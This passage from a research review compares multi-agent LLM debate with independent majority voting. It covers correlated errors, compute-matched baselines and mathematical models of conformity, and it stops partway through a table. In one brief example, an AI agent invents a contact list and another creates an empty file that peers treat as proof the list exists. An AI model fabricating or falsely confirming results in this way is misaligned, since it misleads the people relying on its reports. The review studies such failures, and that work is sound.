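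"Wrong" here means a judge disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The annotators were divided on many items, so some shared errors may be reasonable interpretations. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined several hundred models' separate answers to multiple-choice questions. The answers came from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on the questions both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

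| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both wrong (%) | 60.0 | 42.3 |
| Expected if wrong answers were random (%) | 33.3 | 12.7 |

The chance rate is lower for the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. All pairs of models on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

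Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find out which pairs of models agreed most. With accuracy held constant, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. The regression's coefficients imply that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on HELM and about 5 on Hugging Face.

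More accurate models may share errors because they are converging in how they reason. Another possible explanation is that models stop making careless mistakes as they improve, and the questions they still get wrong are those with one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being correct.

Some errors that models appear to share are mistakes in the answer key. Bradley compared how 37 models answered MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the official answer was incorrect or more than one option was right. Such cases were rare, and *Shared Item-Level Error* also suggests that bad answer keys are a minor cause of shared error. An audit flagged 5.5% of its questions, and removing them changed the models' average shared error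 by only 5.3%.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A recent legal benchmark shows how shared errors affect a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

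The 87% needs a different baseline from Kim and colleagues' 60% because it seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%, and two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would average 67%. The paper gives no chance rate, so it is unclear how far the 87% exceeds chance.

The vote's accuracy is clearer evidence that the models' errors are correlated. The 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and if their errors had been independent, a majority of them would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The vote fell well short of that, though it beat the average model by almost ten points and scored higher than 11 of the 15. Majority voting therefore helps unless one already knows which model is best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help.

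They also report that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the group "knows" the answer but cannot recover it by voting. That inference is weak, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some of the hardest questions had obvious causes of shared error. Two required a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. On others, the correct option was "both" or "none", but the models chose a more specific answer.

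Models share only some of their errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested ways of choosing among 12 solutions written by Qwen3-235B. Choosing by agreement with other models worked better than choosing the most frequent answer among the 12 on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. But it could not correct errors that the other models also made.

### What this means for voting and discussion

On the difficult questions in the third row of the table of examples, each agent is right only 30% of the time. With two options, the initial vote of five agents will be wrong on 84% of these questions, and a vote of more agents would be wrong even more often.

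A discussion starts from the same answers. An agent with the correct answer will usually find that most of its peers disagree, and if it gives in, the group reaches a wrong consensus. If agents followed the majority, this would happen on 48% of all questions in that example.

On about 17% of the difficult questions, all five agents would start with the wrong answer, leaving none to argue for the right one. They could then correct the error only by noticing it when they reconsidered or by getting new information. If an agent starts with the correct answer, it may persuade the others, especially if they can check its argument, as with Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles.

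### Telling shared errors from conformity

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for failures that agents share because they run on the same or similar models. It distinguishes these failures from conformity, which develops while agents interact. Hiding peers' answers prevents conformity but does not correct errors the agents already share.

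Sometimes the error shows whether agents made it independently or picked it up from one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents organising an event. One of them, running OpenAI's o3, invents a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look up the list, creates an empty file with a matching name, which the others treat as proof that the list exists. The agents spend four days searching for it. They are unlikely to have invented the same list separately, so the belief must have spread between them.

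With an ordinary wrong answer, an experimenter has to record the agents' initial answers and also run a reflection control, as Hao and colleagues did. Suppose that 8% of questions start with a wrong consensus, 13% have one after the agents reconsider alone, and 20% have one after debate. Peers cannot have caused the initial 8%. Reconsidering alone adds five points, and exposure to peers adds a net seven.

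Without such a control, an experimenter may credit communication with agreement that already existed. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) shows how large this mistake can be, although its agents learned words from images and were not language models. After several rounds of feedback about one another's choices, the agents were unanimous on 97.8% of test items. Without feedback, they were unanimous on 93.3%, because they all used the same image-recognition network.

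To test whether separate answers agree more than their accuracy alone would predict, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept the judges' error rates the same but broke any link between their mistakes on particular items. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, so the test cannot rule out that some items were easy for people and hard for every model.

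Shared errors and conformity can also contribute to the same wrong consensus. In Shu's debates about computer programs, every wrong final verdict had majority support from the start, but most became unanimous only during the debate.

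## Debate compared with independent voting

When agents give different answers to a question, they can vote or debate. Both methods usually do better than a single agent. It is harder to tell whether debate does better than voting, because a debate uses far more computation than a single answer, and the result depends on how many answers the vote includes to make up for that difference.

### What one debate costs

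Five agents that each answer once and revise twice write 15 responses. If their final vote beats a single agent, that is little evidence that the debate helped, because a vote over several independent answers usually beats a single agent too.

Matching the number of responses still leaves out the text that debating agents read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers use as many tokens as one debate:

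matching answers = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds including the initial answers, and *r* is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads in the prompt. If the question takes up 200 tokens and each response 300, *r* is 0.6, and the five-agent debate uses as many tokens as 15 + 2 × 20 × 0.6 = 39 independent answers.

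Two methods that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time, because a model reads the tokens of a prompt together but writes its response one token at a time. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates running time from the number of calculations and the time it takes to load the model's weights. Its formulas imply that, on the hardware used in the paper, Llama-3.1-70B takes about twelve times as long to write a token as to read one. At that ratio, the same debate takes as long as 18 independent answers.

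| What the comparison holds equal | Independent answers in the vote |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one agent) | 1 |
| Number of agents | 5 |
| Number of responses | 15 |
| Estimated running time | 18 |
| Total tokens | 39 |

A debate that does worse than a vote over its own five initial answers has been outperformed by a method that uses much less compute. Even if the debate does better than that vote, it might still do worse than a vote over 15 or 39 independent answers.

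### Early doubts

Huang and colleagues compared debate with voting, using the same number of responses for each. They used GSM8K with three agents and two rounds, as in the original debate paper. According to Wunderlich and colleagues, debate did not beat voting.

Two papers from 2024 raised similar doubts. Smit and colleagues, in *Should we be going MAD?*, found that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers. Wang and colleagues (not the group that introduced self-consistency) found that a single agent could do about as well as a group discussion if its prompt described the problem in enough detail. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that both papers relied on narrow evidence. Smit and colleagues concentrated on medical questions, while Wang and colleagues used three sets of questions and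 a single-agent prompt tailored to them.

### Voting over the agents' own initial answers

Choi and colleagues ran a broader comparison on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), CommonsenseQA, and predicting which of two chatbot responses people had preferred. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the vote used those initial answers. The table shows the average percentage correct, with debate scores after two, three and five revisions.

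| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Independent voting | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, every agent reads all the others | 73.8, 71.1, 70.5 | 69.3, 67.9, 67.6 |
| Debate, sparse | 73.3, 72.2, 71.6 | 69.9, 67.9, 67.5 |
| Debate, central aggregator | 65.5, 66.1, 66.7 | 60.9, 60.5, 56.7 |

Voting had the best average for both models, although it used at most a third as many responses as debate. If the experiment had compared debate only with a single agent, the first two forms of debate would have looked successful after two revisions. Longer debates usually did worse. To explain the results, Choi and colleagues propose a theoretical model in which discussion leaves an agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged.

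For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic. Voting was right 99% of the time on that benchmark, while two rounds of all-see-all debate scored 76%, below the single agent's 81.4%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Llama's gap depends less on arithmetic, and voting still led 69.7% to 67.2% without it.

Debate scored higher than voting on a few benchmarks. On professional medicine, Qwen's vote scored 79.4% and every form of debate scored between 80.5% and 81.6%. On CommonsenseQA, all nine debate scores exceeded the vote's 83.0%, the best of them by 2.7 points, or eight questions if the benchmark had 300, as the scores suggest. Llama's debates predicted people's preferences better than its vote did, with up to 54.0% against 49.7%, but neither method did much better than guessing between two responses, which would be right about half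 the time.

Voting and debate scored nearly the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K the vote scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%, and on HellaSwag both scored 86.7%. A single Qwen2.5-32B agent scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, well below the 7-billion-parameter model's 87.1%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at grade-school mathematics, so the scoring program may have failed to read some of its answers.

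Other comparisons of votes before and after debate have produced conflicting results. The vote's accuracy usually fell in the groups that Wynn and colleagues tested, barely changed in Shu's debates about computer programs, and rose greatly on Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, where an agent can easily check a proposed solution.

### Five published methods

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedures of Du and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues, along with three later ones: Exchange-of-Thought, ChatEval and AgentVerse. The later methods assign roles to agents, and AgentVerse also has a judge. The researchers set each method to about six model calls per question and used nine benchmarks and four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the GPT-4o-mini tests.

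| Method | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | AGIEval (human exams) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 65.3 | 79.5 | 63.9 | 91.1 | 71.7 |
| One answer, reasoning step by step | 80.7 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 93.6 | 72.9 |
| Independent voting | 82.1 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 74.0 |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 94.9 | 75.4 |
| Liang and colleagues' debate | 75.5 | 68.1 | 61.7 | 90.9 | 51.9 |
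| Exchange-of-Thought | 67.9 | 80.1 | 65.1 | 91.4 | 75.9 |
| ChatEval | 79.1 | 81.1 | 68.9 | 93.6 | 69.4 |
| AgentVerse | 80.4 | 80.7 | 63.9 | 92.7 | 64.5 |

Voting was usually the best method. No debate method did significantly better than even a single agent reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding agents or rounds rarely changed this. AgentVerse did well on one programming benchmark, HumanEval, but unlike the single agent, it could run the code it wrote.

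The comparison was unfair to two of the methods. The voting agents were told to reason step by step, but the prompts for ChatEval and for Du and colleagues' debate did not explicitly ask for this. On MMLU, that instruction alone raised a single agent's score by 15 points. Du and colleagues' debate scored seven points below voting on the same benchmark, so the prompt could account for the whole deficit. Both methods improved when Zhang and colleagues added the instruction. The other three methods already included step-by-step reasoning, so their losses to voting are better evidence against debate.

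Zhang and colleagues also overstate one result. They write that, with GPT-4o-mini, Du and colleagues' debate method did worse than the step-by-step agent on all nine benchmarks, but in their own figures debate was ahead on GSM8K and MATH and level on MMLU-Pro.

### An audit of nine papers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine papers on multi-agent systems and sorted the results by baseline. Five of the papers compared their systems with both a single greedy answer and a sampled baseline, such as a vote over several answers. Switching from the single answer to the sampled baseline reduced the multi-agent systems' measured advantage by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Of 123 results in which a multi-agent system beat the single answer, 53 showed no advantage over the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 leads over the single answer had been small enough to be due to chance.

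The 3.6 points measure only how much sampling improves on a single answer, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, because the multi-agent system's score is the same in both comparisons and cancels out. The 474 comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines are more directly relevant. In these, the multi-agent system scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better than the baseline in 74% of them. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 against resource-matched ones. The comparisons came from different papers, so the type of baseline may not explain the difference.

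The audit's nine papers include those by Choi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm the results above. Zhang and colleagues' paper contributes more than a third of the configurations, and without that paper the average deficit falls to 2.9 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the nine papers are not a random sample of the literature. Six of them are skeptical audits, and some of the systems are tool-using coding agents rather than debates.

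Papers that introduce a method may have the opposite bias. One method in the collection beat the baselines in its original paper by 8.9 points, but scored 2.4 points below the baseline in a later audit by other researchers.

### Equal numbers of answers and equal tokens

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored about 58% with 13,982 tokens. The estimated difference, debate minus voting, was −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5. Debate therefore showed no gain, but a modest one cannot be ruled out.

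Debate ended in a wrong consensus on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The two methods were wrong about equally often, but debating agents were much more likely to agree when they were wrong, while independent agents were usually divided. Debate would therefore mislead anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy.

In another condition, the agents read messages about other questions instead of their peers' real messages. They still scored 55.0%, so relevant messages improved the score by at most a couple of points compared with irrelevant ones.

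In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate and voting with the same number of responses on a much larger set of models, 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Each task had 100 questions. In the debates, three copies of a model each answered once and revised twice, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers. The table gives the average percentage correct.

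| Task | Single agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on the last three tasks. Compared with voting over nine independent answers, it tied on the first three tasks and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate had far more input tokens, so it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

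Revisions after the first added little accuracy. In ten teams made up of different models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% for the initial answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level for three more rounds.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that could have affected other experiments. Some models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a debate prompt full of such responses can exceed the software's maximum length. The agents then return empty responses, which the scoring program marks wrong, so debate can appear less accurate than it is if experimenters don't check for them. In some of Qwen3.5-27B's seven-agent debates, 93% to 100% of the final responses were empty. In a comparison covering several group sizes, debate initially trailed voting by 1.8 points, but the gap shrank to less than 0.1 points after the researchers raised the limit and reran the affected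 debates.

### Groups of different models

Copies of one model share many errors, so a group of different models has more to gain from either method. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning each response in a debate to GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. With Du and colleagues' procedure, the mixed debates averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for debates using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for those using only Llama. Each of the four methods they tried did better with the mixture than the average of its two single-model versions, by a relative 2.7% to 8.2%, but one of them, AgentVerse, still did worse with the mixture than with GPT-4o-mini alone.

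The main results don't include a vote over the same two models, so the gain could come from using different models rather than from their discussion. Voting over answers from GPT-4o-mini alone did about as well as the mixed debate, averaging 80.4% compared with 80.0% on the seven benchmarks whose answers can be tallied.

Ferreira and colleagues added the missing control by comparing debates in 80 teams of three different models with votes over nine answers from the same three models. The vote was right on 89.4% of questions and the debate on 88.4%. The difference was small but fairly certain (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6 points), and it was nearly the same on a second sample of questions. Through debate, the weaker teams sometimes beat their best member by ten points or more, but voting produced even larger gains in those cases.

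Debate among five agents drawn from four models generally tied with voting over fifteen answers. When the team included two copies of its weakest model, debate beat voting by 2.8 points on MMLU. This was the only significant win for debate among the mixed-model teams, and it may be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

During debate, teams that mixed different models overturned 63.7% of their wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Agents that only followed the majority could not have produced either result. An agent from a different model is less likely to share the majority's error, so mixed teams may more often include an agent that can point it out. But agents also correct errors when they reconsider alone, and no control condition measured how often that would have overturned these majorities without debate.

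The figures are also consistent with the slight advantage for voting. They count only the cases where the first three answers produced a wrong majority, and leave out the correct majorities that debate broke up. The control vote had six more answers that could outweigh a wrong majority among the first three. Across all the debates, 7.6% of agents' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Debate therefore improved the answers on balance, but using the same number of independent answers improved the vote at least as much.

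Assigning different personas to copies of one model is an easier way to make a group diverse, but it worked badly when Ferreira and colleagues tried it with small models, using personas such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Compared with debate without personas, three nearly identical personas reduced accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and more varied personas reduced it by less.

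Choi and colleagues' results with professional roles were more mixed. On medical questions, a Qwen2.5-7B group that included a doctor and a psychologist scored up to 84.2% with debate and 82.4% with voting. On GSM8K, a group with a mathematician, a lawyer and other roles scored 93.7% with voting and at most 89.0% with debate.

### Results in favor of debate

The strongest evidence for debate on ordinary examination questions comes from Wunderlich and colleagues. They tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using many settings of voting and debate that took up to about 20 times as long as a single answer. A single agent scored 64.3%. Voting scored at most 68.7%, with ten answers, and debate at most 70.0%, with four agents and two rounds.

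A related method, mixture-of-agents, scored 71.4%. The first layer of agents answers the question, each agent in the next layer writes a new answer after reading all of theirs, and a single agent combines the last layer's answers. Unlike debating agents, these agents do not accumulate a record of earlier rounds in their prompts.

Debate's 1.3-point lead is smaller than the stated uncertainty of about three points on each score. Debate also had more chances to produce a high score by luck, because the researchers could vary both the number of agents and the number of rounds, while for voting they could vary only the number of answers. They defend the result by pointing to similar patterns across neighbouring settings, a second benchmark and a smaller model. When the budget covers at most three answers, they too recommend voting.

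Measuring compute by running time also favors debate, since reading peers' responses takes little time. With the same total number of tokens, voting could have used more answers, although its accuracy had stopped rising at around ten. Mixture-of-agents does not always outperform voting either. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a two-layer version scored 7.2 points below voting at equal tokens.

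Debate may be more useful for checking another model's work. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had two different models decide whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake. The responses were newly written mathematics problems, checks of factual claims, and judgments of whether a question was answerable.

The researchers argue that the usual instructions give agents the wrong aim, because agents make misleading claims when they compete for a judge's approval and drop useful objections when they seek consensus. In their alternative, two agents debate only if their initial answers differ. Each supplies evidence the other has missed, concedes correct points and marks its quotations so that a program can verify them. A judge then decides.

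They scored the methods by

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged responses that really contained a mistake, and recall is the share of mistakes that the method flagged. The table gives averages over ten runs, out of 100.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
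| Collaborative debate | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 | 42.9 |

Collaborative debate between two models beat the better model working alone when both were similarly good at the task. GPT-4o-mini did better alone than in debate with Mistral-Small, which was much weaker.

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with voting at equal budgets. Drawing more answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama raised the joint vote's score to only about 82, even with 28 calls. Collaborative debate scored 86.3 in a run without random sampling but averaged 83.5 over ten sampled runs, so its advantage over voting may be as small as a point or two.

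A method can also raise its F2 score by flagging too many responses. If 60% of the responses contained mistakes, a program that flagged every response would score 88. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, collaborative debate scored 76.3 in the run without sampling, compared with 74.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 74.3 for a simple vote.

The method helped less on questions with a single answer. With 16 calls, it scored 90.6% on GSM8K, while voting among answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 90.8%. On a set of hard competition problems, it solved six (20.0%) and voting solved four (13.3%), but voting was ahead with four or eight calls.

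### When the winner changes

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, found that the best method can differ even between two models of the same size. They limited each method to 960 tokens per question. Voting used three answers, while in the debate two agents criticized each other and a moderator decided. The questions came from GSM8K and from MuSiQue, which requires connecting several facts. The "either method" column gives the share of questions that at least one of the three methods got right.

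| Questions and model | Single agent | Vote over three | Debate | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral-3-8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 95.3 |

Debate's one win, on MuSiQue, is hard to interpret because the median output was between 422 and 518 tokens for debates and between 26 and 117 for votes. The GSM8K results are also hard to interpret, because debating agents had only 192 tokens for their initial answers, which may have been too few to solve some problems. Ministral's answers also became much less reliable with random sampling, which made its vote easy to beat.

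The last column suggests that a system could gain a lot by choosing the right method for each question. On MuSiQue, debate helped most when the three independent answers were all different. On those questions, Llama's accuracy was 16% with voting and 35% with debate, and Ministral's was 19% with voting and 25% with debate. A vote among three different answers can only pick one of them, so debate had a low baseline to improve on. When at least two answers agreed, debate did slightly worse than voting for both models.

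Hu and colleagues therefore tried debating only when all three answers differed. This raised accuracy by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral over the best single method, though neither gain was statistically significant. The rule cannot help when all three answers are the same and wrong, because it never starts a debate.

### What separates the two camps

How studies measure resource use explains only part of their disagreement. Voting looks best when total tokens are limited, because what the debating agents read counts in full. Debate compares more favorably when the limit is running time. But Ferreira and colleagues found no advantage for debate even when both methods wrote the same amount and reading was not counted.

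The task probably matters more. Most of the results against debate come from arithmetic, school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, where all agents read the same question and independent answers are easy to produce and count. The favorable results are strongest where agents can check a claim against rules or evidence, as in Wu and colleagues' puzzles and Chen and colleagues' error detection. Chen and colleagues also used pairs of different models and changed what the agents were trying to do, so their result cannot be attributed to the task alone.

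There is little evidence on how model strength affects the results of debate. Wunderlich and colleagues found their small gain with a 70-billion-parameter model, and many of the negative results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B and found no general advantage for debate. The experiments also used different prompts and different numbers of agents.

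None of these experiments compares debate with a matched vote on a current frontier model. The commercial models they use, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old and were inexpensive when released. Wunderlich and colleagues excluded models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do. Ferreira and colleagues included some small reasoning models. They chose small models partly because the strongest ones already answer nearly every question in the usual benchmarks correctly, which leaves debate little to improve.

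Harder benchmarks leave teams room to improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, Pappu and colleagues' team of stronger models missed many questions that at least one member could answer. But they compared the team with its best member, not with a vote over as many independent answers as the discussion used.

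## The mathematics of when discussion helps

Experiments have not settled whether discussion makes a group more accurate, so several researchers have worked out what should happen in theory. Some prove that debate leaves agents' average accuracy unchanged, while others prove that it can beat a vote. These results seem to conflict mostly because the researchers make different assumptions about how useful a peer's answer is to the agent that reads it.

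### Beliefs as counts

To explain why voting did so well in *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. An agent with counts of 30 and 20 has the same belief but holds it more firmly. A round of debate then works as follows:

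1. Every agent draws an answer at random, with probabilities in proportion to its counts.
2. Every agent looks at the answers it can read, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each.
3. The agents answer again, using their new counts.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is an example. It can rise or fall a long way, but it has no tendency to do either.

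Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if it equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. Suppose the agent's counts add up to *S*, its belief is *p*, and it reads *n* answers. If the average belief behind those answers is also *p*, it can expect *np* of them to be right, so

expected new belief = (*Sp* + *np*) ÷ (*S* + *n*) = *p*

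The condition holds for identical agents that all read one another, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. It can fail in a ring, where agents read different answers and their beliefs diverge. An agent that has read only wrong answers will then tend to move back towards its neighbours' beliefs. If the agents start with different beliefs but the same total count, and everyone reads everyone, individual beliefs may drift but the group's average belief is still a martingale.

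### A round of debate among five agents

Suppose five identical agents each start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. The table shows what can happen in one round.

| Right initial answers | Probability (%) | New counts | New belief | Chance that the next vote is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3 and 7 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 4 and 6 | 0.4 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 50.0 |
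| 3 | 34.6 | 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 8 and 2 | 0.8 | 94.2 |

A vote on the initial answers is right in the last three rows, whose probabilities add up to 68.3%. Weighting each new belief by its probability gives an average of 0.6, as the theorem requires. Weighting the last column the same way gives 66.7%, so the vote has become slightly less accurate, although the average agent has not.

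The vote gets worse because all five agents have read the same initial answers. If more of those answers than usual were wrong, every agent's belief in the correct answer falls, and the agents are more likely to make the same mistake. The correlation between the agents' correctness rises from 0 to 0.05, so their five votes are worth about 4.2 independent ones. A second round lowers the vote's accuracy to 66.2%. Agents that started with counts of 30 and 20 would hardly react to one another, and their vote would still be right 68.2% of the time after one round.

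The same effect helps on questions where the agents are usually wrong, because discussion that carries no information about the truth makes the vote less likely to pick whichever answer the agents favor. With starting counts of 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, the vote's accuracy rises from 31.7% to 33.3%.

Copying has a larger effect. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses agents that copy a randomly chosen peer with a fixed probability and otherwise keep their answer. The expected number of right answers again stays the same, but the group eventually becomes unanimous, and it is then right only as often as a single agent was at the start. In the example, the vote's accuracy would fall from 68.3% to 60%. If all the agents instead adopted the majority answer, the vote's accuracy would stay at 68.3% and each agent's accuracy would rise to match it.

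A group that ends unanimous is only as accurate as one of its members, so it would have great difficulty beating a vote that uses the same number of tokens. If one debate uses as many tokens as 39 independent answers, and each answer is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over the 39 is right about 90% of the time. The discussion would have to raise individual accuracy from 60% to about 90% to match the vote. The required improvement is smaller when separately generated answers share errors, because adding votes then improves accuracy less.

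### How well the prediction fits

Choi and colleagues tested their theorem by plotting the agents' average accuracy after each of five revisions, and most of the lines are nearly flat. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on CommonsenseQA went from 82.3% after the first revision to 83.4% after the fifth. Formal logic was an exception, with the same model's accuracy falling from 49.4% to 40.5%.

The plot also leaves out the first exchange, where the largest changes happened. A single Qwen agent averaged 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on GSM8K, but after one revision the debating agents averaged 54.0% and 77.4%. A martingale should not fall that far on average across a hundred or more questions. The cause is unclear, but Choi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some agents as they discussed their peers' work.

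They also tested this more directly by repeating the next round five times from the same starting point and averaging the results. On formal logic, with two models and three rounds each, the average was within 2.4 percentage points of the starting accuracy. The theorem may therefore describe the first round less well than later ones, when most agents have stopped changing their answers.

### Constant rates of correction and loss

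Sajjadi Mohammadabadi takes a simpler approach that ignores beliefs. Suppose that in every round an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability *a*, and an agent with a right answer loses it with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the answers is right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

The two terms cancel when *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). A group below this level improves and a group above it gets worse, provided that 0 < *a* + *b* ≤ 1.

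With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the level is 66.7%. A group that starts at 80% accuracy keeps 90% of its right answers (72 points) and corrects 20% of its wrong ones (4 points), so it falls to 76%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55%. Each round closes 30% of the remaining distance to that level, so the next round takes the two groups to 73.2% and 58.5%.

An outside check that rejects bad changes can raise the level that accuracy moves towards. If it accepts 90% of corrections and only 10% of losses, the correction rate in the example falls to 0.18 and the loss rate to 0.01, and the level rises from 66.7% to 94.7%. To find out whether the discussion itself helped, a researcher would have to give the voting agents the same check.

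Debate can fail to improve accuracy even when it corrects wrong majorities at a higher rate than it loses right ones. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), debate corrected 5 of 48 wrong majorities (10.4%) and lost 6 of 152 right ones (3.9%). Because there were more than three times as many right majorities as wrong ones, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. These rates are for the group's vote, whereas Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *a* and *b* apply to individual agents.

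A threshold calculated from a finished debate only restates whether accuracy rose and doesn't explain why. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that it exceeds the initial accuracy exactly when corrections outnumbered losses. Agents that ignored their peers and answered again would also produce both corrections and losses. On average these would be equally common, and the threshold would equal the current accuracy. The correction and loss rates therefore need a reflection control, in which agents answer again without seeing their peers' answers.

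### When peers change the rates

Constant rates mean that a wrong agent is equally likely to correct itself whether none or all of its peers are right. Herding violates this assumption, because an agent's chance of changing its answer depends on how many peers disagree with it. In Hao and colleagues' test with invented peers, GPT-4o corrected 5.6% of its wrong answers when no peer was right and 89.2% when three were.

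Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares constant switching rates with two alternatives. In the first, the chance of switching is proportional to the share of peers with the other answer. In the second, it is proportional to the square of that share, so a large majority has much more influence than a small one. The table shows the percentage of agents that are right after one round under each of the three, for a large group discussing one question, again with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1.

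| Chance of switching | 20% start right | 50% start right | 80% start right | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
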